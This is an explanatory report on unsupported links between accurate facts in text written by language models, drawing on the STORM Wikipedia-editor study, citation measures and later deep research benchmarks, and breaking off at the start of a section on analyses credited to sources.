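# Unsupported links between accurate facts in text written by language models

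## Facts, citations and the links between them

An unsupported link is a connection between two facts, or between a fact and the text's subject, that no cited source makes and that the sources together do not establish. The writer may state it, as in "A led to B", or leave readers to infer it from two facts placed side by side. Language models produce such links when they write long articles from documents on the web. Every name and date in such an article can be right while the account of how the facts are related is wrong or only a guess.

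Experienced Wikipedia editors found unsupported links between accurate facts when they reviewed articles by STORM, a research-and-writing system from Stanford University. Shao, Jiang and colleagues (2024) named the problem in *Assisting in Writing Wikipedia-like Articles From Scratch with Large Language Models*. It matters more now that many people rely on deep research systems, in which one or more language-model agents search the web and write a long report with citations.

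### How a language model writes from sources

A language model can write about most subjects using what it learned from its training text. Its knowledge of rare subjects is patchy, though, and a reader cannot check where a sentence came from. Developers therefore often give the model documents to work from. The system runs a search, selects passages that seem relevant to the question and puts them into the prompt (the text a model receives before it starts to write), with an instruction to answer from the passages and cite them.

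Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, tested a simple version of this arrangement. They split Wikipedia and a large collection of web pages into 100-word passages, typically gave the model the three or five that best matched a question, and had it put passage numbers after each statement. One sample answer, on when the United States broke away from England, cites two passages for the declaration of independence in July 1776 and a third for the Treaty of Paris, "later" signed in September 1783.

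STORM worked on a larger scale, collecting about 100 sources for an article. It then wrote an outline and drafted the article section by section, retrieving the documents closest in meaning to each section's headings. In both systems, the facts come from separate documents and the model writes the sentences that connect them.

### What a citation is supposed to guarantee

Readers take a citation to mean that the cited page supports the sentence. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) made this expectation a standard for machine-written text, called Attributable to Identified Sources. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) had human judges apply a simple form of the standard, in which a sentence passes if an ordinary listener would agree with it after "according to the cited webpages"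 is added to the front. This tests support rather than truth, so a sentence can pass by accurately repeating a mistaken page, or fail despite being true because it cites the wrong page.

The underlying relation is entailment. A passage entails a sentence if the sentence must be true whenever the passage is true. "The town has three churches" entails "The town has a church", but the reverse does not hold. Language researchers use a looser standard than logicians do. They count a sentence as entailed if a person who read the passage would normally conclude that the sentence is most likely true. This leaves some room for disagreement about how much general knowledge a reader may use.

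Liu and colleagues defined two measures on this basis. Citation recall is the share of statements needing support that get it from their cited sources. They hold that every statement about the outside world needs support, even an obvious one such as "The Pope is Catholic". Citation precision is the share of citations that help to support the statement they accompany. A text that cited every page on the internet after every sentence would have high recall and very low precision.

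Gao and colleagues used a model trained to recognise entailment for the judging, and expressed the measures as formulas. Let φ(P, s) be 1 if passage P entails sentence s, and 0 otherwise.

- A sentence s has a recall of 1 if it has at least one citation and φ(P, s) = 1, where P is all its cited passages joined end to end. Otherwise its recall is 0.
- A citation c is irrelevant if φ(c, s) = 0 and the remaining citations, joined, still entail s. It has a precision of 1 if the sentence has a recall of 1 and c is not irrelevant.

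A text's recall is the average over all its sentences, and its precision is the average over all its citations. *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) adapts these measures to sources that include media other than text.

The passages should be joined before they are judged, because a sentence can legitimately draw on several sources that each support only part of it, and a measure should not penalise this. Liu and colleagues give the example of a sentence listing two health benefits of cycling, improved cardiovascular health and lower cholesterol. One cited page covers only the first benefit and the other only the second, so each gives partial support and together they support the whole sentence.

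### One sentence taken apart

According to a STORM article about Lahaina, a town in Hawaii, "religion has remained the paramount aspect of Hawaiian life in Lahaina" throughout its history and in every daily activity. The article cited a web page titled "Religion, Beliefs & Spirituality", which covers religion as part of Hawaiian life but does not mention Lahaina.

Shao and colleagues found the sentence when they checked their own system's citations. They used an AI judge (a language model that grades or compares texts) to flag sentences that the cited passages did not entail. One researcher then reviewed the flagged sentences in ten articles by hand. They classed this one as "improper inferential linking".

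The philosopher Stephen Toulmin devised a scheme for everyday arguments that shows where the Lahaina sentence goes wrong. *Elements of Argument*, a university textbook, treats three of its parts as essential. The claim is the conclusion someone wants others to accept, the grounds are the evidence for it, and the warrant is the reason the evidence supports the claim. People often leave the warrant out because their listeners supply it without thinking. The table compares the Lahaina sentence with an example about the Electoral College, which formally elects the American president. The example comes from *Toulmin Model of Argumentation*, a handout from the University of Texas at San Antonio.

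| Part | Electoral College | Lahaina |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claim | The US should abolish the Electoral College. | Religion has always been the paramount aspect of Hawaiian life in Lahaina. |
| Grounds | The Electoral College gives small states undue influence. | Religion is part of Hawaiian life. |
| Warrant | No state should have undue influence on presidential elections. | Missing. It would have to be something like: what holds of Hawaiian life in general has always held in Lahaina, and just as strongly. |

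Some warrants that go from a whole to one of its parts are good. State law applies in every town of the state, so a page about Hawaiian traffic law can support a sentence about driving in Lahaina. But a port or a plantation town may have different customs and beliefs from the islands as a whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* entry calls the mistake of moving a property from a whole to its parts the fallacy of division. For example, an investigative team can be excellent without every member being an excellent researcher, since some members may do administrative work. So even if the cited page did support the word "paramount" for Hawaii in general, applying it to Lahaina would need separate support.

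A missing warrant is easy to overlook here because the sentence reads as a plain fact about a town, followed by a citation, rather than as an argument. In *ReportLogic*, Zhao, Huan and colleagues (2026) apply Toulmin's scheme to whole reports by deep research systems. One of their eight criteria is whether the steps from evidence to conclusion are explicit. They point out that a report can cite accurate statistics and read well, yet leave its central claims without adequate support.

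### Two kinds of link, and how they differ from hallucination

The Lahaina sentence contains a fact-to-topic link, which connects a piece of retrieved information to the subject of the text. A fact-to-fact link connects two pieces of retrieved information to each other, and a single word can create one. Suppose a model had both cycling pages in its prompt and wrote that cycling improves cardiovascular health *by* lowering cholesterol. Each half of the sentence has a source, but neither page covers how the two benefits relate, so the pages don't support the "by". The sentence may well be true, at least in part.

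Many links are sound. In the answer about American independence, "later" also links two facts, and the two dates establish that link even if no passage contains the word.

Factual hallucination, in which a model generates a statement of fact that is false or has no basis in any source, is the better-known failure. Readers can usually check such a statement by looking it up. For example, STORM's article on the 2022 Crimean Bridge explosion dated the bridge's completion to June 2020. According to the cited page, a scheduled passenger train had already crossed the bridge in December 2019, and it opened to freight trains on June 30, 2020. Shao and colleagues attribute the error to inaccurate paraphrasing, but the result is still a wrong date, which a reader can catch by opening the source.

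An unsupported link may be true, false or undecidable from the sources. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "Unemployment decreased in the fourth quarter because the government eliminated the gasoline tax", where the tax was eliminated in the second quarter. Suppose that one source confirms the fall in unemployment and another confirms the date of the tax cut. The tax cut may have caused the fall, but so may new industrial machinery or stronger demand from abroad, and neither source can show which did. Automatic fact-checking usually splits text into atomic facts, which are minimal statements that each hold one piece of information. Someone who checks the sentence this way will find two correct facts and may never examine the "because".

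The border between the two failures is not sharp. As a statement about the town, the Lahaina sentence has no basis in its source, and many people would call it a hallucination. The error arises differently, though, because the model had a real page and wrongly applied its content to Lahaina. Shao and colleagues make a similar distinction, tracing STORM's unsupported sentences mainly to improper inferences and inaccurate paraphrasing rather than invented content.

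### Red herring and overspeculation

Shao and colleagues described the editors' complaints with two terms, "red herring" and "overspeculation". "Red herring" is an established term in the study of argument for an irrelevant point that diverts attention from the issue. Walton's *Classification of Fallacies of Relevance* (2004) discusses a textbook example in which a professor complains about parking on campus and someone replies with a story about the professor's love affair. Even if the story were accurate, it would have no bearing on parking. *Multitask Instruction-based Prompting for Fallacy Recognition* (Alhindi, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2023) collects definitions, including one that counts a diverting point as a red herring "even if it is true".

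Walton counts a distraction as a red herring only if there is evidence in the text that the arguer used it as a deliberate tactic. A prosecutor who should prove that the defendant committed murder, but instead proves at length that murder is a horrible crime, commits a different fallacy on Walton's account, "wrong conclusion", which is more like a mistake than a trick. Other writers are less strict. Alhindi and colleagues cite the philosopher Christopher Tindale for a class of diversions that may be intentional or unintentional, and Fallacy Files, a reference site, extends "red herring" to any argument whose premises are logically irrelevant to its conclusion.

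The 2024 use of the term is closest to that wide sense. In a machine-written article, a red herring is material that the model has associated with the subject without good reason, such as the long digression about the band KISS that one editor found in an article on an Australian football final. Nobody assumes that the model meant to divert anyone, and often there is no disputed issue to divert attention from, since an encyclopedia article is not a debate. AI researchers still use the older sense too. In *Truth or Sophistry?*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) test whether models abandon correct answers under pressure from red herrings and other fallacies that are intended to mislead them.

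Overspeculation means stating an inference as established when it goes further than the sources do. The material can be entirely relevant, but the claim is too strong. Toulmin's scheme also has a part for this, the qualifier, which is a word or phrase that limits a claim. The UTSA handout contrasts the flat statement that people who meditate have better mental health with the more careful statement that many people who meditate find it helpful.

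Careful wording can often repair overspeculation. A writer with only the general page on Hawaiian religion could write that religion is part of Hawaiian life, and presumably of life in Lahaina too. Even that might break Wikipedia's rule against drawing new conclusions from combined sources. Adding "presumably" would not fix the passage about KISS. An editor would have to cut the passage or find a source that connects the band to the match.

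## What Wikipedia editors found, and what later measurements show

Shao and colleagues came across unsupported links while testing whether STORM, which does a lot of research before it writes, produces better articles than a simpler system. They asked experienced Wikipedia editors to compare the two, and the editors raised the problem in their comments. A separate check of STORM's citations then found the same kind of error. Both studies were small and tested a system built on models from 2023. Later studies of deep research systems are much larger, but they count unsupported links together with other failures.

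### How the editors compared the articles

The ten editors each had at least 500 edits and more than a year of experience, and three had contributed for over 15 years. The researchers found them through a page on Meta-Wiki, where Wikipedia volunteers coordinate their work, and by contacting people who had recently approved new articles. Each editor received $50.

The researchers drew 20 topics at random from a collection of recent, heavily edited Wikipedia articles. They used recent articles so that the models would not have seen the human-written versions in training, and they excluded those versions from the search results. STORM and the simpler system each wrote an article on every topic. The simpler system searches for the topic, drafts an outline, searches again with the section titles and then writes one section at a time. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote the final text for both.

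Two editors judged each pair of articles, for a total of 40 comparisons. A web page showed them each article next to the snippets it cited. They scored each article from 1 to 7 on five aspects, said which they preferred, and could add comments.

| Aspect | Simpler system | STORM | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interest | 3.63 | 4.03 | 0.077 |
| Organisation | 3.25 | 4.00 | 0.005 |
| Relevance | 3.93 | 4.15 | 0.347 |
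| Coverage | 3.58 | 4.00 | 0.084 |
| Verifiability | 3.85 | 3.80 | 0.843 |

The editors preferred STORM in 26 comparisons and the simpler system in 14. This lead is clear but not overwhelming, since 40 tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about 8% of the time. Each p-value in the table is likewise the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two systems were equally good. Only the improvement in organisation is statistically significant at the usual threshold of 0.05.

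The verifiability rating is the most relevant to unsupported links. The editors applied Wikipedia's standard, "verifiable with no original research", so they could mark down an article for drawing new conclusions even if every fact in it had a source. On the researchers' scale, a 4 meant that evidence usually supported the claims, with perhaps a few lapses, and a 7 meant strict adherence to the rule against original research. Both systems averaged slightly below 4.

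STORM's additional research therefore brought no measurable gain in verifiability, but a small difference between the two systems could easily go undetected with 40 ratings of each.

The editors also disagreed a good deal with each other. Shao and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement observed between raters (D_o) with the disagreement that chance alone would produce (D_e):

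α = 1 − D_o / D_e

Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. Verifiability had the highest of the five values, 0.388, which means that the editors disagreed about 61% as much as they would have by chance. Organisation had the lowest, 0.221. Averages over 40 ratings reduce the effect of this disagreement, but it matters more in the next step, in which the researchers looked at individual comparisons.

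### The comparisons STORM lost

To find STORM's weaknesses, the researchers examined the 14 comparisons in which an editor had preferred the simpler system. They excluded three because the editor's preference did not match the editor's own ratings. In at least six of the remaining 11, the editor had given STORM the lower score for verifiability.

The researchers then read the articles and the editors' comments. They concluded that the low scores came from red herrings and overspeculation. The distinction between fact-to-fact and fact-to-topic links comes from this analysis.

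So the original diagnosis may rest on as few as six comparisons and the researchers' interpretation of why the scores were low. They chose those comparisons because STORM had lost them, and they don't report a similar analysis of the 26 it won. STORM's articles in those 26 may have contained just as many unsupported links that mattered less to the editors. The researchers also don't say how often the simpler system made such links.

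Shao and colleagues attribute the problem to collecting more information. This is plausible, since a system with more facts has more opportunities to connect them wrongly, but the ratings do not establish it. If STORM's larger collection of sources had made its articles much less verifiable overall, their average rating should have been clearly lower than that of the simpler system's articles, and it was not. The extra sources may have improved the support for some statements while encouraging bad connections between others. Testing this would require counting the unsupported links in both sets of articles.

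### What the editors complained about

Shao and colleagues also sorted the editors' written comments on STORM's articles into five main complaints.

| Complaint | Mentions |
| --- | --- |
| Emotional or unneutral wording | 12 |
| Red herrings, or association of unrelated sources | 11 |
| Missing important information | 6 |
| Poor handling of time-sensitive information | 5 |
| Problems with the organisation of sections | 5 |

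Red herrings are a close second, well ahead of missing information. However, the researchers' three example comments describe rather different problems.

One editor's comment concerns an article on Typhoon Hinnamnor, which struck East Asia in 2022. The editor objected to the inclusion of American polling and added that "links to climate change shouldn't be made unless explicitly connected by the source". The second objection is to an unsupported fact-to-topic link. Climate change may well have affected the typhoon, and a page about climate and storms in general may be accurate, but the editor wanted a source that connected climate change to this storm.

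Another editor considered the digression about KISS in the article on the 2022 AFL Grand Final unnecessary because the article could have linked to Wikipedia's page on the band. The editor was objecting to what the article included, and did not say that it got the band's history wrong or invented a connection between the band and the match. A long account of the band would have been out of place even if KISS had a real connection to the event.

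The third comment, on an article about the film *Gehraiyaan*, is milder. The editor thought the sourcing was "mostly fine" but pointed to two citations that were not directly related.

Of these three comments, only the one about the typhoon clearly describes an unsupported link. The 11 mentions therefore include both unsupported links and ordinary irrelevance, and the published examples are too few to show how many there are of each.

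Some complaints about tone may actually be about unsupported links. Shao and colleagues use an editor's comment on the Lahaina article as an example of unneutral wording. The editor counted 17 uses of the word "significant" and objected to "vague and unsupported claims" about broader political importance. But saying that a place had political importance links it to other events, and doing so without a source is overspeculation.

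Some inflated language comes from the source rather than the writing system. The article on *Gehraiyaan* described a festival as "highlighting the power of stories in reshaping narratives about communities". The editor acknowledged that the source said this, but thought it too promotional for an encyclopedia. The system had copied the connection from its source, and its mistake was to repeat it as fact. Shao and colleagues attribute the lack of neutrality in STORM's articles mainly to promotional material on the web. Someone has to check the source to tell whether the system copied an exaggeration or invented it.

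The numbers in the table are not error rates either. The editors wrote about whatever struck them, and nobody asked them to mark every unsupported link, so an article without such a complaint may still have contained several. People who write for Wikipedia also make unsupported links, which is one reason the site has a rule against them, and the study cannot show whether STORM made more. Each editor did compare one STORM article with its human-written counterpart after the main evaluation, but the researchers used this comparison to ask how useful STORM would be, and they give no verifiability ratings for the human articles.

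All ten editors agreed that the system could help them before writing, when they collect sources and plan an article, and eight thought it would help them edit an article on a new topic. Despite their unsupported links, the drafts still had some use for people who intended to check and rewrite them.

### The check of STORM's citations

The second piece of evidence is the citation check that turned up the Lahaina sentence, and it does not depend on the editors. Mistral 7B-Instruct, a small open model, classified 84.83% of the sentences in STORM's articles as entailed by the cited passages. One researcher then categorized the failures in ten randomly chosen articles.

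| Finding | Share of failed sentences |
| --- | --- |
| The sentence had no citation | 47% |
| The source did support the sentence | 15% |
| Software had split the text in the wrong place | 12% |
| Other | 1% |
| Improper inferential linking | 14% |
| Inaccurate paraphrasing, or an irrelevant source | 11% |

So only a quarter of the failures were clear cases of a citation that didn't support its sentence. Nearly half of the failed sentences had no citation, and the measure counts such sentences as unsupported. In another 15% of cases, the researcher thought the AI judge was wrong. The splitting errors arose because the software that divides a text into sentences can treat the full stop in an expression such as "Bhatia et al." as the end of a sentence, leaving a fragment that no source could support.

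The remaining 25% were genuine errors. The most common type, according to the paper, was improper inferential linking. Paraphrasing errors and irrelevant sources account for 7% and 4%, though it is unclear which figure belongs to which. That leaves 14 of the 25 percentage points for inferential linking, or 56% of the genuine errors.

If about 15% of sentences failed the check and 14% of those contained an improper link, then about 2% of all sentences did. The researchers limited STORM to about 3,000 words per article. An article of that length might have 100 to 150 sentences, including two or three with improper links. Across all ten articles, the 14% represents only about 20 to 30 sentences, so the figure would have changed noticeably if the researcher had judged a few sentences differently.

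The true frequency could well be higher than 2%. The researcher examined only the sentences that Mistral had rejected, so any improper link that Mistral had accepted was not counted. The sentences without citations may also have contained improper links, but the analysis puts them all in one group. Checking one sentence at a time also cannot detect a connection that the article implies only by placing two sentences together.

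The boundaries between the types of error are uncertain too. Shao and colleagues illustrate "irrelevant source" with an article on LK-99, a material that some researchers had claimed was a room-temperature superconductor. According to the article, people had compared the material's performance with the way video games such as *Battlefield 2042* adjust their resolution. The article cited a guide to the best PC settings for the game, which had nothing to do with LK-99. The source was irrelevant, but the sentence also joins a retrieved fact to the article's subject without support, so it is an unsupported link as this report uses the term. If all the "irrelevant source" errors were similar, unsupported links would account for 18 or 21 of the 25 genuine errors instead of 14.

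Only one annotator, a member of the team that built STORM, made these decisions. Unlike the editors' ratings, they therefore have no measure of agreement to show how much such decisions vary from person to person.

The two studies partly support each other. The editors read whole articles and commented on what bothered them, while the researcher compared single sentences with their sources, and both found facts joined without good reason. But both studies covered the same system, STORM, in which GPT-4 wrote the articles and the older GPT-3.5 did much of the preparatory work. Current models are far more capable. The 2% and the 56% describe STORM as it was in early 2024 and are not error rates for the deep research systems of 2026.

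### Failures in the reports of deep research systems

By 2025, researchers were studying reports from commercial deep research products. For *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues at the phone maker OPPO collected about 1,000 reports and sorted their failures into 14 types. They call the result the Deep Research Failure Taxonomy (DEFT).

They began with a set of failure concepts based on two earlier studies, which they used as examples in their prompts. Five language models from different developers then analysed what had gone wrong in each case and labelled the failures, adding a new label where no existing one fitted. The researchers merged overlapping labels until 51 remained. They then grouped these into the 14 types over three rounds, in which three human experts independently labelled samples of the cases and met to settle their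 differences. When the team applied the scheme to 36 further cases from two systems that had not been used to develop it, they found no new type.

None of the 14 types isolates unsupported links. Four of them come near, and the definitions show how much else each one covers.

| Type of failure | Share of all failures | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strategic content fabrication | 18.95% | Invented methods, data or case histories that imitate scholarly work |
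| Verification mechanism failure | 8.72% | Failure to verify sources or cross-check data before writing |
| Deficient analytical rigor | 4.31% | Unverified conclusions stated with too much confidence, but also vague language and missing practical detail |
| Information integration failure | 2.91% | Contradictions, faulty logic and unsubstantiated claims in work that draws on several sources |

Fabrication is the most common of the 14 types, but it consists largely of factual hallucination. Overspeculation fits best under deficient analytical rigor, and a bad link between facts fits best under information integration failure. Together, these two types make up about 7% of the failures. This figure doesn't measure how common unsupported links are, because both types include other problems and such links can also be classified under other types.

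In one example from the paper, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research had to estimate the size of the Chinese market for carbon contact strips, which urban trains need to draw electric current. Its estimate was based on a replacement rate of about six times a year, taken from a 2017 industry report. Zhang and colleagues classify this as "information handling deficiency", another of their categories, for poor extraction or use of available information. The estimate also needs a warrant that the 2017 rate holds for the trains and period in question. Without one, applying the old figure to this market is an unsupported fact-to-topic link.

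Several of the types penalise the opposite fault, making too few connections. "Structural organization dysfunction" includes a failure to "establish meaningful connections among elements", and "Limited analytical scope" includes a failure to capture relationships between different dimensions of a problem. The tasks also encourage making connections. One is about the role that the need for closure, a dislike of ambiguity and disorder, plays in the acceptance of misinformation. Its checklist requires the report to explore psychological variables that link the two, but that item does not require a source to establish the link.

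Asking for connections is reasonable, since a report without any would be a list. But a developer who used these criteria to improve a system would encourage it to make more connections, and would have no separate measure of how many of the new ones lacked support.

The percentages are shares of the failures that the team identified, so problems with integration made up 2.91% of those failures, not of all reports or sentences. Models did the first round of labelling, so errors that models tend to overlook are probably under-represented. Agreement between human experts and an AI judge was high for the three broad groups into which the 14 types of failure fall (reasoning, retrieval and generation), with average alphas of 0.82 and 0.85 for the two systems tested. Those values do not show that people would agree on whether a particular inference goes too far.

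Zhang and colleagues also measured citation accuracy, which ranged from about 66% for the best system to about 5% for the worst. This measure, too, combines every reason a citation might fail. These figures cannot be compared directly with STORM's 85% because the tasks and judges were different.

### Long chains of dependent conclusions

A report's main conclusion often depends on several earlier ones, so a bad link near the beginning can undermine the later ones that rely on it. *Mr.LHDR* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 AI systems on such chains, using 102 short-answer questions. Each question requires about 12 intermediate conclusions on average, most of which depend on earlier ones. Every question also requires some non-text evidence, such as a photograph or a map.

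In one question, the system has to identify Penguin as the publisher of a book from a picture of its cover. One line of research leads from Penguin's founder, Allen Lane, to his uncle's publishing house, The Bodley Head, then to Thomas Bodley, the Bodleian Library in Oxford and its tower, completed around 1619. A second leads from the redesign of Penguin's logo to the design firm Pentagram and its co-founder Alan Fletcher, who graduated from the Royal College of Art in 1956. The answer is the number of years between the two dates, 337. If the system misidentifies the publisher, both lines of research go wrong.

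Guo and colleagues scored the answers in several ways. Suppose a question requires m conclusions, and let a_j be 1 if the answer correctly states conclusion j and 0 otherwise.

- The checklist score is the average of a_j over all m conclusions.
- The dependency-aware score is the average of s_j, where s_j is a_j multiplied by the s-values of all the conclusions on which j directly depends. A conclusion with no prerequisites has s_j = a_j.

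For example, in a chain of four conclusions where each depends on the one before, a response that states the first, second and fourth correctly has a checklist score of 3/4. Its dependency-aware score is 2/4, because the fourth conclusion gets no credit without the third.

The difference between the two scores indicates how often a response states a conclusion without the steps that lead to it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which gave the most correct final answers, scored 73.6% on the first measure and 70.3% on the second. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 46.7% and 37.8%. This part of the benchmark comes closest to measuring links, but it does not measure unsupported ones, because the conclusion is correct and the system may have worked out the missing step without writing it down.

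A reader who checked only the final answers would have missed similar gaps behind some of the correct ones. GPT-5.5 answered 44 of the 102 questions correctly, but in nine of those cases it left out at least one required conclusion. OpenAI's o3 Deep Research did the same in 13 of its 33 correct answers.

The 25 systems failed to state a required conclusion correctly in 17,409 of 30,775 cases (56.6%). Guo and colleagues call all of these conclusions "unsupported", including those that a system never reached because its web browser had failed. In a study of citations, by contrast, an unsupported statement is one that the text contains but its sources do not back up.

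An AI model then labeled each of the 17,409 failures. The most common label, at 33.8%, was "knowledge override", meaning that the system ignored specific visual evidence and answered from what it had learned in training. The label closest to an unsupported link is "incorrect reasoning", for cases in which the system had the right facts but made a logical error in drawing a conclusion from them. It accounts for 20.6% of the failures, or about 3,600, but it would also cover other errors, such as a mistake in subtracting 1619 from 1956.

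Both stages of the analysis relied on AI judges. The model that identified the failures agreed with the majority of ten other models about 87% of the time on whether a response had correctly stated a required conclusion. Guo and colleagues report no comparable check of the labels describing why a response failed.

Failures became more common further along the chains. The researchers gave each conclusion a depth, which is zero if it has no prerequisites and otherwise one more than the depth of its deepest prerequisite. They divided each question's conclusions into three ranges of depth. Systems failed on 48.8% of conclusions in the shallowest range, 55.3% in the middle one and 69.3% in the deepest. The same pattern held in each of the four groups of systems they tested.

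One possible explanation is that errors accumulate. If each step depends on the last and a system gets each one right 95% of the time, it has about a 60% chance of completing ten steps without an error. But later steps may also be harder in themselves, or systems may leave more of them out. Guo and colleagues warn that the pattern does not show that early failures caused the later ones.

The pattern also may not extend to long reports, because the benchmark uses short answers and checks only for conclusions on a fixed list. A response that stated the required conclusions could add several unfounded connections without losing a point. Readers of a long report need to worry about those added connections.

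One of the published responses contains an unsupported link between accurate facts. The question describes a railway line in Wales to a port town and a ferry from there across the Irish Sea to Dublin. It asks about a lighthouse at the end of a long sea wall at the port where the ferry arrives. OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research correctly identified the Welsh port as Holyhead, but then described Holyhead's breakwater, which is 2.75 kilometres long and has a lighthouse at the end, and cited a web page about that lighthouse. The breakwater and lighthouse are real and the citation is relevant to them, but they are on the wrong side of the Irish Sea, and the system's final answer was wrong. Checking the description of the lighthouse against its source would not have revealed the error.

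## The forms an unsupported link takes

The answer about Holyhead attached an accurate description of a lighthouse to the wrong port. In other unsupported links, the text states a cause that no source gives, or attributes an opinion to a critic who never expressed it. Published examples fall roughly into six forms, which differ in the words that create the link and in what a source would have to contain to support it. The forms overlap, and one sentence can combine several.

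| Form | Words that often carry the link | What a source would have to contain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A general statement applied to a particular case | "implying", or just the subject's name | The same statement about this case, or a reason why it holds in every case |
| A cause asserted between two events | "because", "led to", "by" | Evidence that one event brought about the other |
| A cause implied by order or a connective | "after", "then", "but", or no word at all | The relation that readers will infer, as well as the two events |
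| Significance attached to a plain fact | "highlighting", "reflecting broader trends" | An assessment of why the fact matters |
| A comparison or digression from an unrelated source | "similarly", "comparisons have been drawn" | A connection between its subject and the subject of the text |
| An analysis credited to a source that lacks it | "the critic argues", "studies recommend" | That analysis, by that author |

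### General statements about particular cases

In the Lahaina sentence, only the words "in Lahaina" tied a statement about Hawaiian life to one town. Readers easily miss such a link because they expect to see the subject's name in an article about it.

Sometimes the text states the inference openly. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reproduces part of a deep research report on whether "grit", or perseverance, helps people understand a spoken foreign language. The report describes a study that measured overall English proficiency, with sections for listening and reading, and found gains linked to perseverance. It treats this result as "implying grittier students had stronger listening comprehension alongside other skills". But as the report describes the study, the gains could have come entirely from the reading section. To support the inference, the study would have to give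 separate results for listening. *DeepFact* includes the passage as context for a different example and does not grade this sentence.

Going from a narrow finding to a broad claim also requires a warrant. Huang and colleagues rechecked part of SciFact, an older collection of scientific claims paired with evidence, and found that it labelled "CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer" as true. The Swedish study behind the label had found no convincing association between common variants of the CHEK2 gene and the disease. But carriers of one rare mutation had about 2.3 times the odds of breast cancer, although the estimate was very uncertain. The study supports a claim about the common variants but doesn't settle whether the gene as a whole is associated with breast cancer.

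### Causes, stated or implied

Suppose one news story reports that a museum dropped its entry fee in 2019, and another reports that attendance rose by 30% the following year. A model that has both stories might write, "Dropping the fee raised attendance by 30%." This causal claim appears in neither story. A survey of visitors or a comparison with similar museums that kept their fees could support it.

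The citation-checking instructions in *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for deep research reports, allow several pieces of evidence to support a claim jointly but tell the AI judge not to "infer missing premises". Under this rule, the two stories show that the two events happened but don't support the claimed cause.

The model could instead write, "After the museum dropped its fee, attendance rose by 30%." The dates support "after", but most readers will take the sentence as an explanation, because there would otherwise be little reason to mention the fee. Two separate sentences in the same order would have a similar effect without any linking word. A careful writer can report both events and add that the stories do not explain the increase.

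A text made entirely of copied sentences can still imply a false relation between them. *Extractive is not Faithful* (2022) examines summaries that software assembles by selecting sentences from a document. In such a summary, a sentence that begins with "but" or "also" may follow a different sentence than it did in the original, and readers then infer a relation that does not exist. The researchers call this "incorrect discourse". They counted only cases with a linking word or phrase, because links without one were rare in their data and annotators would have found them ambiguous. Their results therefore don't measure how often sentence order alone misleads readers.

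In texts about people, the invented cause is often a motive. *DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a conversation in which someone asks an AI assistant for a steak and mushroom recipe. A faulty summary says the person asked "probably because they were hungry", though nobody in the conversation mentions hunger. The word "probably" marks this as a guess but does not give it a source. The example is also close to factual hallucination, since the conversation supports the request but not the hunger that supposedly caused it.

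### Significance attached to a plain fact

Some of the most recognisable unsupported links are claims about why a fact is important. Wikipedia's guide to signs of AI writing, a non-binding advice page for editors maintained by the volunteer project AI Cleanup, collects many examples from real articles and drafts. The volunteers observe that chatbots often end a sentence with a superficial comment that uses an "-ing" verb, such as "highlighting", "reflecting" or "contributing to".

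An article on the Statistical Institute of Catalonia gave the institute's founding date, 1989, and added "marking a pivotal moment in the evolution of regional statistics in Spain". The date cannot support that judgement, though a history of Spanish statistics might. An article on the Algerian town of Douéra gave a population of about 56,998 and added "creating a lively community within its borders", but a census figure cannot show how lively a town is.

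A draft article about the linguist Jacques Blois said that a conference volume from 2010 had cited one of his works, "demonstrating the ongoing relevance of his research". A citation shows only that somebody referred to the work, possibly in passing or to disagree with it. A claim of lasting relevance would need a source that discusses his influence on later research.

Articles about animals and plants often combine this form with a general statement applied to a particular case. One article on *Lethrinops lethrinus*, a fish from Lake Malawi, said that the species had no specific conservation assessment. It then called the general health of the lake crucial to the fish's survival, and listed overfishing and pollution among the factors that "could potentially impact their populations". Those dangers may well be real, but a page about the lake would not establish that they threaten this species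 in particular.

According to the guide, models tend towards the statistically most likely wording, so they replace an unusual, specific fact with a positive description that would fit many subjects. If so, a rough test is to put another subject's name into the phrase. "Marking a pivotal moment" would fit the founding of almost any institution, which suggests that the phrase did not come from a source about the one being described. The test can't prove this, because people write such phrases too, and a model may have copied one from a promotional page.

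The Decoder's *Here's how to spot AI writing, according to Wikipedia editors* reports that Wikipedia editors recommend looking for several signs together before deciding that a chatbot wrote a text. Someone looking for unsupported links doesn't need to decide who wrote the text, because a claim of importance needs a source either way. The editors also warn against treating the telltale words as the problem to fix. Replacing "marking a pivotal moment" with "this was important for Spanish statistics" would leave the unsupported link in place.

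### Comparisons and digressions

The article on LK-99, the supposed superconductor, introduced the video game *Battlefield 2042* with "comparisons have been drawn", which leaves out who drew them. The cited source, a guide to the game's settings, contains no such comparison and so does not support the sentence. Even if a source did contain one, the comparison might not belong in an encyclopedia article. The digression about KISS in the article on the football final raised the same question of relevance.

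A text can have an irrelevant citation without containing an unsupported link. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a scientific paper that credits organic materials with a contribution to electronic devices and cites, among other references, a study of how male moths respond to the pheromones of younger and older females. An error in the system that resolves DOIs, the permanent identifiers of academic papers, had led thousands of unrelated studies to cite the moth paper. The sentence on electronics does not mention moths, so a correct reference might support it fully. The LK-99 sentence includes the irrelevant material in the text itself, so replacing the reference would be enough only if somebody had actually made the comparison.

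*Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) examines how AI systems answer when asked whether anyone has already studied a research question. In one test, the researchers gave six systems the same papers to work from. The systems described some of the papers as near matches for the question, but independent checks rejected 26 of these 38 descriptions (68%). Each rejected description was a fact-to-topic link between a real paper and a question the paper did not come close to answering.

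The overall answer could still be right. In another set of 138 wrong near-match claims, between 58% and 90% of each system's errors appeared in answers in which the system acknowledged that the question was still open. A reader who checked only the conclusion would have found nothing wrong, but could have misunderstood what the cited papers had studied.

### Analyses credited to a source

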